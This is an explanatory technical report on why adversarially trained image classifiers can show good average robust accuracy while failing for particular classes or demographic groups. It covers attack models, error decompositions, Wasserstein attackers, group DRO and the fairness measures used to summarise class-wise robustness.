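# Average and group-wise robust accuracy: why a classifier can resist attack on average and fail for some groups

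## Perturbations, groups and robust accuracy

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still labels correctly when an adversary may alter each one slightly. Researchers usually report the average over a test set, which can differ greatly from the robust accuracy for particular kinds of input. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured these differences in a ResNet18 image classifier trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 93% of automobiles correctly without an attack and 67% under attack. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. Averaged over all ten classes, robust accuracy was about 44%. The dataset contains as many cats as automobiles, so a shortage of cat pictures does not explain the gap.

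Those numbers are now out of date. With the same limit on the adversary, the strongest CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes from the public leaderboard RobustBench has an average robust accuracy of 75.28%, and the mean over 98 models is 53.44%. The order of the classes seems to have changed less. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard class by class, and cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and automobile the strongest in 10. These scores are averages of proven lower bounds on the change needed to alter a prediction, not accuracies under attack, so they cannot update the 17% figure. They do suggest that the weakness on cats was not limited to one network.

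### What the adversary may do

An adversarial example is an input close to one the classifier gets right, but altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) requires the altered input to lie within a distance ε of the original and to remain a valid input, which for an image means that every pixel value stays in its normal range. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget.

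A robust accuracy figure means little without its norm and budget, because the changes a budget allows depend on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The figures for cats and automobiles come from an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows every colour value in the image, on a scale from 0 to 255, to move by up to 8 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and moving all of them by 8 steps produces a change of ℓ2 length about 1.7. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is only 0.5, which allows a shift of little more than 2 steps per value when spread evenly. As expected from the smaller budget, the 20 models on Bunzel's ℓ2 list average 76.36% robust accuracy, against 53.44% on the ℓ∞ list.

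Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so the adversary can choose the most damaging perturbation for each input separately. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the budget also allows the adversary to leave an input unchanged. Clean error and robust error are one minus the corresponding accuracy.

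Nobody can try every perturbation of an image, so researchers search for a damaging one. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It starts at the input or at a random point nearby and computes which small change would most increase the classifier's loss, a numerical measure of how wrong the output is. It takes a step that way. If the step has left the permitted region, it moves back to the nearest point inside, and then it repeats:

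x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π is the projection back onto the region.

Finding a misclassified point proves that a classifier isn't robust at that input, but PGD can miss points that a better search would find, so it tends to overstate robustness. Croce and Hein tested over 50 published models with AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two attacks of different design. For 13 models, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had reported.

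Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. PGD perturbs each batch of training inputs so as to raise the current model's loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, S for the set of permitted perturbations, and E for the average over inputs x with their labels y. That average runs over the whole population. Nothing in the formula refers to cats, and the loss on cats counts only in proportion to how common cats are.

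### Three kinds of group

In this report, a group is a subpopulation that the researcher defines before the attack. Group robust accuracy is robust accuracy over the members of one group, and worst-group robust accuracy is the lowest group robust accuracy among the groups studied. In the opening case, the worst group was cat, with a robust accuracy of 17%. The robustness gap was 50 percentage points between cat and automobile, and about 27 between cat and the average.

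The images in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, can be grouped in several ways. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to train models that predict whether someone's hair is blond or dark. If the images are grouped by hair colour, the groups are the classes the model predicts. They can also be grouped into men and women, a demographic category the model is not asked to predict. Using both gives four combinations of label and attribute, the smallest of which is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

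Crossing the label with an attribute is useful when the two go together in most of the data but not all of it. A model can then do well on average by using the attribute to predict the label, but it will fail on examples where the two don't match. With ordinary training and no adversary, the CelebA model reached 94.8% clean accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst combination. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Clean accuracy there was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst combination.

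Concerns about fairness are most obvious when the groups are demographic. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) give an example from UTKFace, another set of face photographs. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5 could change a model's prediction of age group for an image labelled black and female, while the prediction for an image labelled white and male withstood a perturbation of the same size. Two photographs can't show how often this happens, and Nanda and colleagues add that predicting age from a face is itself a flawed task. They also point out that whether a classifier treats groups alike may depend on how the data are divided, so a model with even results across classes could still have uneven results for men and women.

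Most of the experiments use classes as groups, because every labelled dataset already records them, but this limits what we can learn about people from the results. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) point out that "fair adversarial training" in work on images often equalises performance across output labels, not protected attributes.

There is also a structural reason to be cautious about applying findings on classes to other groups. When the groups are classes, the classifier's decision boundary runs between them, so moving it to give cats more room leaves less for dogs. When the groups are men and women in a hair-colour task, both groups lie on both sides of the boundary, and the problem has no such built-in trade-off.

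The finding about cats and automobiles is at best a hypothesis about people, and Rivas and Frank's results on people look different. They used Adult, a set of census records, to train models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In their logistic regression, the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions on clean data was 18.95 percentage points after ordinary training and 18.48 after adversarial training. Under the strongest attack, the difference grew by 4.91 points in the ordinarily trained model and by 0.70 in the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore barely changed the existing disparity but prevented most of its growth under attack. However, this is a gap in predictions, not in accuracy, and Rivas and Frank cite earlier work on the same records in which adversarial training made another measure of unfairness worse.

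### Clean error and boundary error

An input can count against robust accuracy because the classifier got it wrong from the start. Or the classifier got it right, but with too little to spare. The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, and if the margin is within the budget, an adversary can push the input across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of such inputs the boundary error, and write

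robust error = clean error + boundary error.

No input falls under both headings, so the equation is exact. It also holds inside any group, and Xu and colleagues apply it class by class. For automobiles, the 33% robust error consists of 7% clean error and 26% boundary error. For cats, the 83% robust error consists of 35% clean error and 48% boundary error. Of the 50-point difference between the two classes, 28 points come from images that the network misclassified without an attack, and 22 from images that it classified correctly but with too small a margin to withstand one. Adversarial training itself created much of the 28-point difference in clean error, so the network would not have had all of it otherwise. The difference in margins also shows among the images that the network classified correctly when clean, where about 72% of the automobiles and about 26% of the cats survived the attack.

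Clean error is a poor predictor of boundary error. Nanda and colleagues give a toy example in which a classifier labels every point correctly, but 70% of the points in one subgroup and 30% of those in another lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary. A second boundary also classifies every point correctly but leaves 30% of each subgroup within that distance, so clean accuracy can't distinguish the two classifiers.

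Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of the edge of its stripe. A classifier that labels every input positive has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no perturbation can change its output.

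The example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and the conflict looks worse when the results are separated by class. The constant classifier labels every input positive, so it is perfectly robust on the positives and wrong about every negative. Average robust error halves, but all of the improvement is on the positives, while the negatives lose all their clean accuracy.

The split also matters for remedies, because a change that improves one part may worsen the other. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) applies the split to data with a protected attribute and reports that fairness constraints may move the decision boundary closer to the inputs. Closing the gap between groups on clean data could therefore make the model more vulnerable to attack.

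### How far a group can fall below the average

Suppose the groups cover the whole population and do not overlap. Write π_g for the share of the population in group g, R_g for that group's robust error, and R for the average robust error. Then

R = Σ π_g R_g

because each failure belongs to exactly one group. (Shah and colleagues use the same identity for their certified scores.) No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total: π_g R_g ≤ R. Divide by π_g, remember that an error rate cannot be more than 1, and the result is

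R_g ≤ min(1, R/π_g).

If a model has 20% average robust error and a group makes up 5% of the population, R/π_g is 4, so the bound is 1 and the model may fail on every member of the group. Those failures would account for 5 of the 20 percentage points. The remaining 15 would come from the other 95% of the population, whose robust error would be about 16%. Average robust accuracy would still be 80%, the same as if every group had 80% robust accuracy. For a group that makes up 40% of the population, the model can fail on at most half of the group. In general, the bound rules out total failure only for groups whose share of the population is larger than the average error.

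Few of the groups that people study are that large. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the test set, and the best model on Bunzel's list has an average robust error of 24.72%. With that average, two of the ten classes could fail completely while the other eight averaged 94% robust accuracy, although there is no reason to think that this happens. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and if they are equally common, the average error would have to drop below 0.1% before the bound ruled out the total failure of one of them. Shah and colleagues found something close to that failure when they scored five ImageNet models. In two of the models, the worst class had a certified score of zero to three decimal places, although the overall scores were 0.280 and 0.360.

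The identity also shows how much an improvement in one group raises the average. If the cats in the opening case had been as robust as the automobiles, their robust accuracy would have been 50 points higher and the average 5 points higher. The same gain for a group with a 1% share would raise the average by half a point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

It matters that the group is fixed in advance. Suppose an auditor instead waits for the attack and then picks the worst-off fraction α of the inputs. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a classifier without randomness, the error on that fraction is exactly min(1, R/α), where R is the average error. At 90% accuracy, for example, the classifier gets every input in the worst tenth wrong. The paper proves this for ordinary error, but the result carries over to robust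 error because each input likewise either survives the attack or fails. The auditor's figure therefore adds no information about the model beyond the average, whereas the robust error on a group fixed in advance, such as the cats, can't be calculated from the average and has to be measured.

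## Why the maximum over perturbations is taken inside the group average

A group's robust error combines a maximum over perturbations with an average over the group's members. The definition takes the maximum first, separately for each member:

R_g = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) | G = g ]

Here G is the group an example belongs to, and the condition G = g restricts the average to group g. With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the maximum is 1 whenever some permitted perturbation makes the classifier wrong, so R_g is the group's robust error. Swapping the two operations gives a formula that looks almost the same:

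U_g = max over δ in S of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) | G = g ]

In U_g, the attacker must add the same perturbation to every member of the group. This attack is usually much weaker than one that chooses a perturbation for each member separately, and it can make two equally robust groups look different.

### One perturbation per example or one for the whole group

U_g is never larger than R_g. For any permitted perturbation d, the loss on each example is at most the loss under the worst perturbation for that example. Averaging over the group preserves this inequality, so the group's average loss under d is at most R_g. U_g is the largest of these averages over all permitted d, so it is also at most R_g.

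The right formula depends on the attacker. R_g fits an attacker who can tailor the change to each photograph, such as someone who uploads altered photographs one at a time. U_g fits an attacker who has to choose a single change in advance, such as someone who sticks a printed film over a camera lens. Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Group-Structured Adversarial Training*, formulate both problems and call the shared change a universal adversarial perturbation. They also give an example without an attacker. Biological samples from different experimental batches often differ systematically, and biologists model this "batch effect" as a single vector added to every data point in the batch. The shared perturbation is therefore the realistic one for a gene-expression classifier that has to work on a new batch.

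A small example shows the problem with using U_g to compare groups that face a tailored attack. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the classifier predicts "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1 in either direction. Group A contains a positive example at 0.5 and a negative example at −0.5. With a shift of −1, the classifier misclassifies only the positive example, and with a shift of +1, only the negative one. Group B contains two negative examples, both at −0.5, and the classifier misclassifies both with a shift of +1.

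| Group | Error at δ = −1 | Error at δ = 0 | Error at δ = +1 | U_g | R_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four examples have a margin of 0.5, and an attacker who can perturb each one separately can make the classifier misclassify them all, so the robustness gap is zero. U_g still gives 50% for A and 100% for B. The formula alone creates this difference, because the members of B happen to be weak in the same direction while the members of A are weak in opposite directions.

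U_g also depends on how finely the data is divided. If each member of A becomes its own group, U_g is 100% for both, even though the examples and the classifier are the same. Splitting a group can't lower its U_g on average, weighting the parts by size, because the perturbation that was best for the whole group can still be used on each part. A small group can therefore have a high U_g simply because one perturbation has to work on fewer examples. R_g doesn't have this bias, since its weighted average over the parts equals R_g for the whole group.

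For groups that cover the population without overlapping, the attackers can be put in order:

max over δ of E[L] ≤ Σ π_g U_g ≤ Σ π_g R_g = R

On the left, the attacker must use one perturbation for all examples. In the middle, the attacker knows only each example's group, so it can choose a different perturbation for each group. On the right, it can choose a different perturbation for each example.

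The difference between the left and middle quantities can be large in practice. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) applied a single perturbation to all the images given to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell unevenly across the classes. With a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy in every class dropped to about 10% or less. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) deliberately exploited this unevenness by constructing one perturbation that makes a network misclassify a chosen set of classes while having little effect on the others.

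Tailored attacks can erase such differences. When Xu and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 against an ordinarily trained network of similar design, robust error was 100% in all ten classes. The experiments used different attacks and networks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that uneven accuracy under a shared perturbation is poor evidence of a robustness gap, because the perturbation may simply have worked better against some classes than others.

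### When the two orders agree

Swapping the operations makes a difference only because δ in U_g is a constant. Suppose that the attacker may instead choose a rule, δ(x, y), that assigns a permitted perturbation to each example. Then

max over rules δ(·) of E[ L(θ, x + δ(x, y), y) | G = g ] = R_g.

No rule can damage an example more than that example's worst perturbation does, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The rule that assigns each example its worst perturbation achieves equality. For a test set of 10,000 images, this proof is complete because a rule is a list of 10,000 perturbations, one per image.

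When inputs follow a continuous distribution, the worst-case loss must be measurable, which roughly means regular enough to have a well-defined average. It can fail to be measurable in the usual sense even when the original loss is measurable in that sense. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that for any positive budget ε there is a Borel set (the standard kind of measurable set) whose enlargement by ε is not Borel. They also repair the definition for inputs that are vectors of real numbers, by showing that the average worst-case loss is well defined whenever the original loss is Lebesgue measurable, a slightly broader condition that covers any loss likely to arise in practice.

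Pydi and Jog assume that the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input, so that the attacker has a measurable rule that attains the maximum. That is, if a sequence of inputs with a loss of at least c approaches some point, the loss at that point is also at least c. Neural networks normally meet this condition because their scores vary continuously with the input, so the misclassified inputs form a closed set if ties count as errors, as they do in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025). Under the same assumption, Pydi and Jog show that an attacker who chooses perturbations at random can do no better than one who follows a fixed rule.

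The result also has a version in terms of distributions, which makes it easier to compare this attacker with others. Two distributions lie within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of each other if, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) puts it informally, perturbing each point by at most ε can turn one into the other. Let P be the distribution of clean examples and let Q range over all distributions within that distance of P. Then

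max over Q of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ] = E_P[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

(Strictly, the left side is a supremum, since a worst Q need not exist without the semi-continuity condition.)

Khim and Loh (2019) give a short proof in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. If the attacker moves every example to its worst permitted position, no example moves further than ε, so the resulting distribution is one of the allowed Qs. The left side is therefore at least as large as the right. Conversely, any allowed Q comes from moving each example by at most ε. The loss at an example's new position can't exceed the worst loss within ε of its old one, so the left side is no larger than the right.

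In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace this result to work from 2017 and note that the worst-case loss on the right is the one used in adversarial training. Their survey covers methods that optimize for the worst distribution in a specified set. Adversarial training is one of these methods, and its set is the ∞-Wasserstein ball.

To apply the identity to groups, we have to prevent the attacker from moving examples between groups. Le and colleagues do this for classes by assigning infinite cost to label changes. The same method works for sex, age or any other attribute. If changing G has infinite cost, every allowed Q contains the same share of each group as P, and the identity holds within each group.

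### Why group membership is no use to this attacker

Le and colleagues show that under the ∞-Wasserstein constraint the attacker's problem separates across data points. Perturbing one example doesn't limit how far the attacker can perturb another, so the attacker finds the highest loss within ε of each point, and the total loss is the weighted sum of those maxima.

An attacker who wants to maximise average error will therefore perturb each cat image in the same way as an attacker who targets only cats. Maximising the overall error also maximises the error in every group, whether the groups are classes, sexes or combinations of the two, so knowing which group an example belongs to doesn't help the attacker. If the attack finds the true maximum for each example, a researcher can run it once and then average the results over any groups the dataset records.

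An attacker who wants to widen the gap between groups, however, has a reason to spare some examples. In the opening case, attacking only the cats could produce a difference of 76 percentage points (83% error for cats against 7% for automobiles) instead of 50. The difference could be even larger if the attacker also perturbed misclassified automobiles so that the classifier labeled them correctly. The robustness gap compares the two groups' worst cases, so it isn't the largest disparity an attacker could cause.

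### A budget shared across examples

Taking the maximum separately for each example depends on each example having its own perturbation limit. Bai, Jiang and He (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, study attackers who may perturb some inputs more than others. In the 1-Wasserstein version, the average distance moved must be at most ε, but any single example may move further. In the 2-Wasserstein version, the average squared distance must be at most ε².

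Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, work out what the 1-Wasserstein attacker does. Let example i have weight p_i in the data and margin d_i, and let v_i be the part of that weight that the attacker pushes into the region of errors. The attacker's problem is to

maximise Σ v_i subject to Σ d_i v_i ≤ ε and 0 ≤ v_i ≤ p_i.

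The attacker faces a fractional knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable goods when one may take part of an item. Every example counts equally per unit of weight, and its margin is the amount of budget each unit uses, so the attacker takes the examples with the smallest margins first. Examples that the classifier already gets wrong have a margin of zero and use none of the budget. The attacker then works upwards from the smallest positive margin until the budget runs out.

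Suppose the data consist of four equally weighted images, two in group A and two in group B, and ε is 1. The per-example attacker can move each image by up to 1. The total-budget attacker has 4 units to divide among the images, so any units used on one group are unavailable for the other. In the table below, retraining raises the margins in A from 1 to 3 and leaves those in B at 2.

| Model | Margins in A | Margins in B | Robust error, limit per example | Error, total budget |
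|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | A 100%, B 0% | A 100%, B 50% |
| After retraining | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | A 0%, B 0% | A 0%, B 100% |

Before retraining, the total-budget attacker uses 2 units to break both images in A and has enough left for one image in B. After retraining, the images in B need the smallest perturbations, so the attacker uses all 4 units there. Error in B doubles although nothing about B has changed. Under a limit per example, B's robust error could not have changed, because it depends only on B's own margins.

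Before retraining, an attacker who wanted to harm only B could also use group membership to skip the easier images in A and break both images in B instead of one. A single attack aimed at average error would therefore understate B's vulnerability, so a researcher who wanted the worst case for each group would have to attack each one separately.

The effect on groups is most uneven when the total budget is very small. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the worst-case error is then the clean error plus ε/η, where η is the smallest margin of any correctly classified example. The attacker uses the whole budget on the correctly classified example closest to the boundary, so if there is only one such example, the whole increase in error falls on its group.

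The 2-Wasserstein attacker's budget limits the squared distance, so large margins use more of it relative to small ones. Before retraining, breaking both images in A would still use 2 units, but each image in B would now use 4. The attacker could break only half of one, for an error of 25% in B instead of 50%.

At the same nominal ε, an attacker with a total budget is at least as strong as a per-example attacker, as Khim and Loh prove, because if no example moves further than ε, the average can't exceed ε either. Le and colleagues measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network with 84.6% clean accuracy. With ε set to 8/255, their strongest attack under each limit reduced accuracy to 55.5% for the per-example limit, 25.2% for the 2-Wasserstein limit and 12.9% for the 1-Wasserstein limit. Much of the extra damage comes from reallocating perturbation between images. A per-example attacker doesn't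 need the allowance for an image that the network already misclassifies, and needs only part of it for an image close to the boundary. An attacker with a total budget can use the remainder on images whose margins exceed 8/255.

These accuracies don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. A group's accuracy under a total-budget attack describes its position relative to the other groups, so measuring the group's own robustness requires the per-example figure.

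### Linear classifiers, and a maximum in the wrong place

For a linear classifier, the difference between tailored and shared perturbations almost disappears. Write the score as f(x) = θᵀx + b, with positive scores for label +1 and negative scores for label −1. A perturbation δ changes the score by θᵀδ, whatever x is. Khim and Loh show that the worst perturbation of ℓp length at most ε moves the score by

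−y ε ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The attacker lowers the score of every positive example by ε‖θ‖_q and raises the score of every negative example by the same amount. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can do this by adding ε times the sign of the corresponding weight to each coordinate of a negative example, and subtracting it for a positive example. This perturbation depends only on the label, so the same one is worst for every positive example, including those it fails to push across the boundary.

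When the groups are classes, U_g and R_g are therefore equal for a linear classifier. They need not be equal when a group contains both labels. Group A in the number-line example has one positive and one negative member, and no shared shift can make the linear classifier get both wrong. A group of men in a hair-colour task would have the same problem, since some are blond and some are dark-haired. In a neural network, the gradient of the score generally varies between inputs, so even two cat images may have different worst perturbations.

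This explains a line in Xu and colleagues' theoretical work that looks like an error. They start from the standard definition of robust error, but in a proof sketch for a linear classifier, and again in the appendix, they rewrite it as

max over δ of Pr( f(x + δ) ≠ y ).

Read literally, this notation allows only one δ for the whole population. But the next line of the proof adds ε to every coordinate of examples in class −1 and subtracts ε from every coordinate of examples in class +1, which is valid only if δ can depend on the class. Because the classifier is linear with equal positive weights, this dependence is also enough to reach the true worst case. The final expression is correct, so the loose notation doesn't affect the results about Gaussian classes that Xu and colleagues derive from it.

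Taking the line literally would change the robust error considerably. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, both with standard deviation 1, the classifier's threshold is at 0, and ε is 0.5. Clean error is 15.9%. If the attacker can shift each class towards the threshold, robust error is 30.9%. If the attacker must apply the same shift to both classes, robust error is only 18.8%, because moving one class towards the threshold moves the other away.

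### Adding a maximum over groups

R_g describes one group at a time. To train a model for the worst group, one adds a second maximum, outside the average:

minimise over θ: max over g of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) | G = g ]

Read from the inside out, the objective is to find the worst perturbation for each example, average the resulting losses within each group, pick the group with the highest average, and choose the model that makes this highest average as low as possible.

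The outer maximum, and an algorithm for minimising it, come from group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues used on CelebA and Waterbirds without an adversary. They assume that the group proportions may change after training. If q_g is the new share of group g, the expected loss is the average of the group losses weighted by q_g. This average cannot exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group. Minimising the expected loss under the worst possible mixture is therefore the same as minimising the loss of the worst group.

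With robust losses in place of ordinary ones, the nested objective accounts for both perturbations of individual inputs by up to ε and any shift in the proportions of the groups. The attacker chooses a new δ for each example, so the maximum over δ goes inside the average. The maximum over g goes outside because the mix of groups is a property of the whole population, while each example has only one group.

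Suppose one model has robust errors of 20% and 60% on two equally large groups, and a second has 45% on both. Adversarial training for the average favours the first model, whose average error is 40%. The nested objective favours the second, even though its average error is 5 percentage points higher.

The position of the minimum matters too. Putting it inside the maximum over groups would allow a separate model for each group, and the result could only be lower or the same:

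max over g of min over θ of R_g(θ) ≤ min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ)

If the groups are classes, the left side is zero, because each class has a constant classifier that always predicts it. All of the worst-class error therefore comes from using one model for every class. If the groups are men and women in a hair-colour task, the left side is usually above zero, since a model for men alone still has to distinguish blond hair from dark. The difference between the two sides would measure how much of the worst group's error results from sharing a model.

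In practice, training replaces the zero-one loss with a smooth loss, and this can change which group counts as worst. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Le and colleagues prove that a model with no robust error can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one with a robust error close to 100%.

One group can have a higher average loss than another but fewer robust errors. Suppose a task has two labels, and under the worst perturbation every member of group A still gets a probability of 0.51 for the correct label. Group A has no robust errors, but its average loss is about 0.67. In group B, 80% of the members get a probability of 0.99 for the correct label under attack, and the other 20% get 0.3 and are misclassified. Group B has a robust error of 20%, but its average loss is only about 0.25. The nested objective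 with cross-entropy would concentrate on A. The errors in each group therefore need to be counted even when the worst-group loss is low.

### Different budgets and fixed membership

The formulas so far use the same set of perturbations S for everyone. The argument would still hold if each group had its own budget ε_g, because the attacker would still solve a separate problem for each example. Separate budgets can make sense when some groups have more opportunity to alter their data than others. For example, if a lender can check the income of salaried applicants more closely than that of the self-employed, the self-employed can misstate theirs by more before anyone notices.

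But the resulting gap would reflect both the classifier's behaviour and the attacker's budget for each group. Robust error never falls as the budget grows, so a researcher could make a weak group look better by testing it with a smaller budget. Equal budgets are needed to show how much of the gap is due to the classifier. Cats would still have a higher error than automobiles attacked at 8/255 even if the attacker could not perturb the cat images at all, because the cats' clean error is 35% and the automobiles' robust error is 33%.

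Group membership has to come from the clean example, because otherwise an attacker could change a group's error rate by changing who is in the group. Suppose an auditor has no record of sex and uses a second network to infer it from the photographs after the attack. Groups A and B have ten members each, and the attacker can cause four errors in A and one in B, so robust error is 40% in A and 10% in B. If the perturbations that cause the four errors in A also make the second network assign those members to B, the auditor will find no errors among the six remaining members of A and five among the 14 apparent members of B. B will seem to be the weaker group, with an error of 36%.

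Fixing group membership in advance doesn't require giving it to the classifier. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example has a group label but that the model doesn't receive the label at test time. Only the person who computes R_g needs to know each example's group.

The correct label also stays fixed at its clean value, which sets a minimum robust error for some groups. Pydi and Jog note that under this definition no classifier can have zero robust error unless the two classes are at least 2ε apart. If the blond and dark-haired examples in one group are closer than that, an attacker can move some of them to the same point, where any classifier must get one of the labels wrong. Part of a robustness gap may therefore reflect how close a group's two classes are relative to the chosen budget, and no change to the model can remove that part without making another group worse.

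## How group robust accuracy is measured and what distorts it

A group's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because attacks can miss perturbations that cause errors. A certificate proves that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction for an image. The share of a group's images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound, because many images without a certificate may also be robust.

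Bounds on two groups' robust accuracy can leave the gap between them very uncertain. Suppose an attack leaves 70% accuracy on automobiles and 25% on cats, while certificates cover 50% of the automobiles and 10% of the cats. The true gap could be anywhere from 25 points (50 minus 25) to 60 points (70 minus 10), even though the attack and the certificates give similar gaps of 45 and 40 points.

### Attacks that miss more in some classes than in others

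A weak attack can distort the gaps between classes because it overstates robust accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and then with 20-step PGD. The stronger attack lowered accuracy on cats from 41.5% to 25.3% and on automobiles from 81.2% to 71.6%, so the gap between them grew by almost 7 points. But weaker classes did not always lose more. Dogs lost 10.8 points, while ships, among the strongest classes under FGSM, lost 15.4.

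Moving from PGD to AutoAttack has a similar effect. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 robust training methods on CIFAR-10, all using the ResNet-18 architecture. In all 11 models, worst-class robust accuracy fell more than average robust accuracy, with mean drops of 4.7 and 3.1 percentage points. With standard adversarial training, average robust accuracy fell from 49.3% to 46.4% and worst-class accuracy from 21.0% to 16.8%.

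AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples and so overestimate robust accuracy. For one of the 11 models, accuracy on the worst class was 20.7% under AutoAttack but 19.5% under an attack with a different loss function. The safest practice is to run several attacks and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

A weak attack can even reverse a comparison between two models. Tian and colleagues also tested a network trained with hypersphere embedding, a variant of adversarial training that normalises the features and weights in the last layer. This network spreads its probabilities fairly evenly over the classes, which makes it hard for PGD to find a useful direction. They therefore multiplied the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which sharpens the probabilities without changing which class comes first.

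| Training method | Average, PGD | Cat, PGD | Average, modified PGD | Cat, modified PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.1% | 25.3% | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 60.7% | 34.5% | 50.4% | 17.6% |

Hypersphere embedding appears to raise robust accuracy for cats by 9 points under ordinary PGD, but lowers it by nearly 8 points under the modified attack. In the same network, switching to the modified attack reduced measured robust accuracy by 24.9 points for deer and only 3.6 for horses, so ordinary PGD had overestimated robustness greatly for some classes and only slightly for others.

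### What each summary measure hides

Reading every class's accuracy is easy with ten classes but not with a thousand, so researchers use summary measures. The table shows five of these, along with the average, for two of the networks that Tian and colleagues attacked with PGD. One network was trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the model's output under attack. Here a_i is the robust accuracy of class i, ā is the mean over classes, and K is the number of classes.

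| Measure | Formula | Standard | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ā | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| Worst-class accuracy | min a_i | 25.3% | 29.4% |
| Range | max a_i − min a_i | 46.3 points | 51.2 points |
| Variance | (1/K) Σ (a_i − ā)² | 224 | 264 |
| Normalised standard deviation | √variance / ā | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Gini coefficient | Σ_i Σ_j \|a_i − a_j\| / (2K²ā) | 0.159 | 0.161 |

TRADES is better by worst-class accuracy, worse by range and variance, and about the same by the last two measures. The results differ because accuracy changed unevenly across classes. Eight classes gained, including cats by 4.1 points and automobiles by 9.0, while birds and trucks each lost a little over a point. Most people would probably prefer TRADES, but a researcher who reported only the variance would call it less fair.

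Worst-class accuracy measures only the class with the lowest accuracy. The other classes could all lose 20 points without changing it, as long as none fell below that minimum. On datasets with many classes, Zhao and colleagues average accuracy over the worst 10% of classes. This measure is less sensitive to chance, but it can hide a complete failure. For example, if one class has 0% accuracy and nine have 10%, the average is 9%.

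The range depends only on the best and worst classes, and it shrinks if the best class gets worse. A small range can also mean that every class is weak. Among the CIFAR-10 models for which Shah and colleagues computed certified scores, the model with the smallest range had a worst-class score less than a quarter as high as the model with the largest range.

Variance takes every class into account, but a class far above the average raises it as much as one equally far below. Its units also differ between papers, which causes confusion. Tian and colleagues give it in squared percentage points, while *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, by Ma, Wang and Liu, uses accuracies between 0 and 1, so a variance of 224 in the first paper would be 0.0224 in the second.

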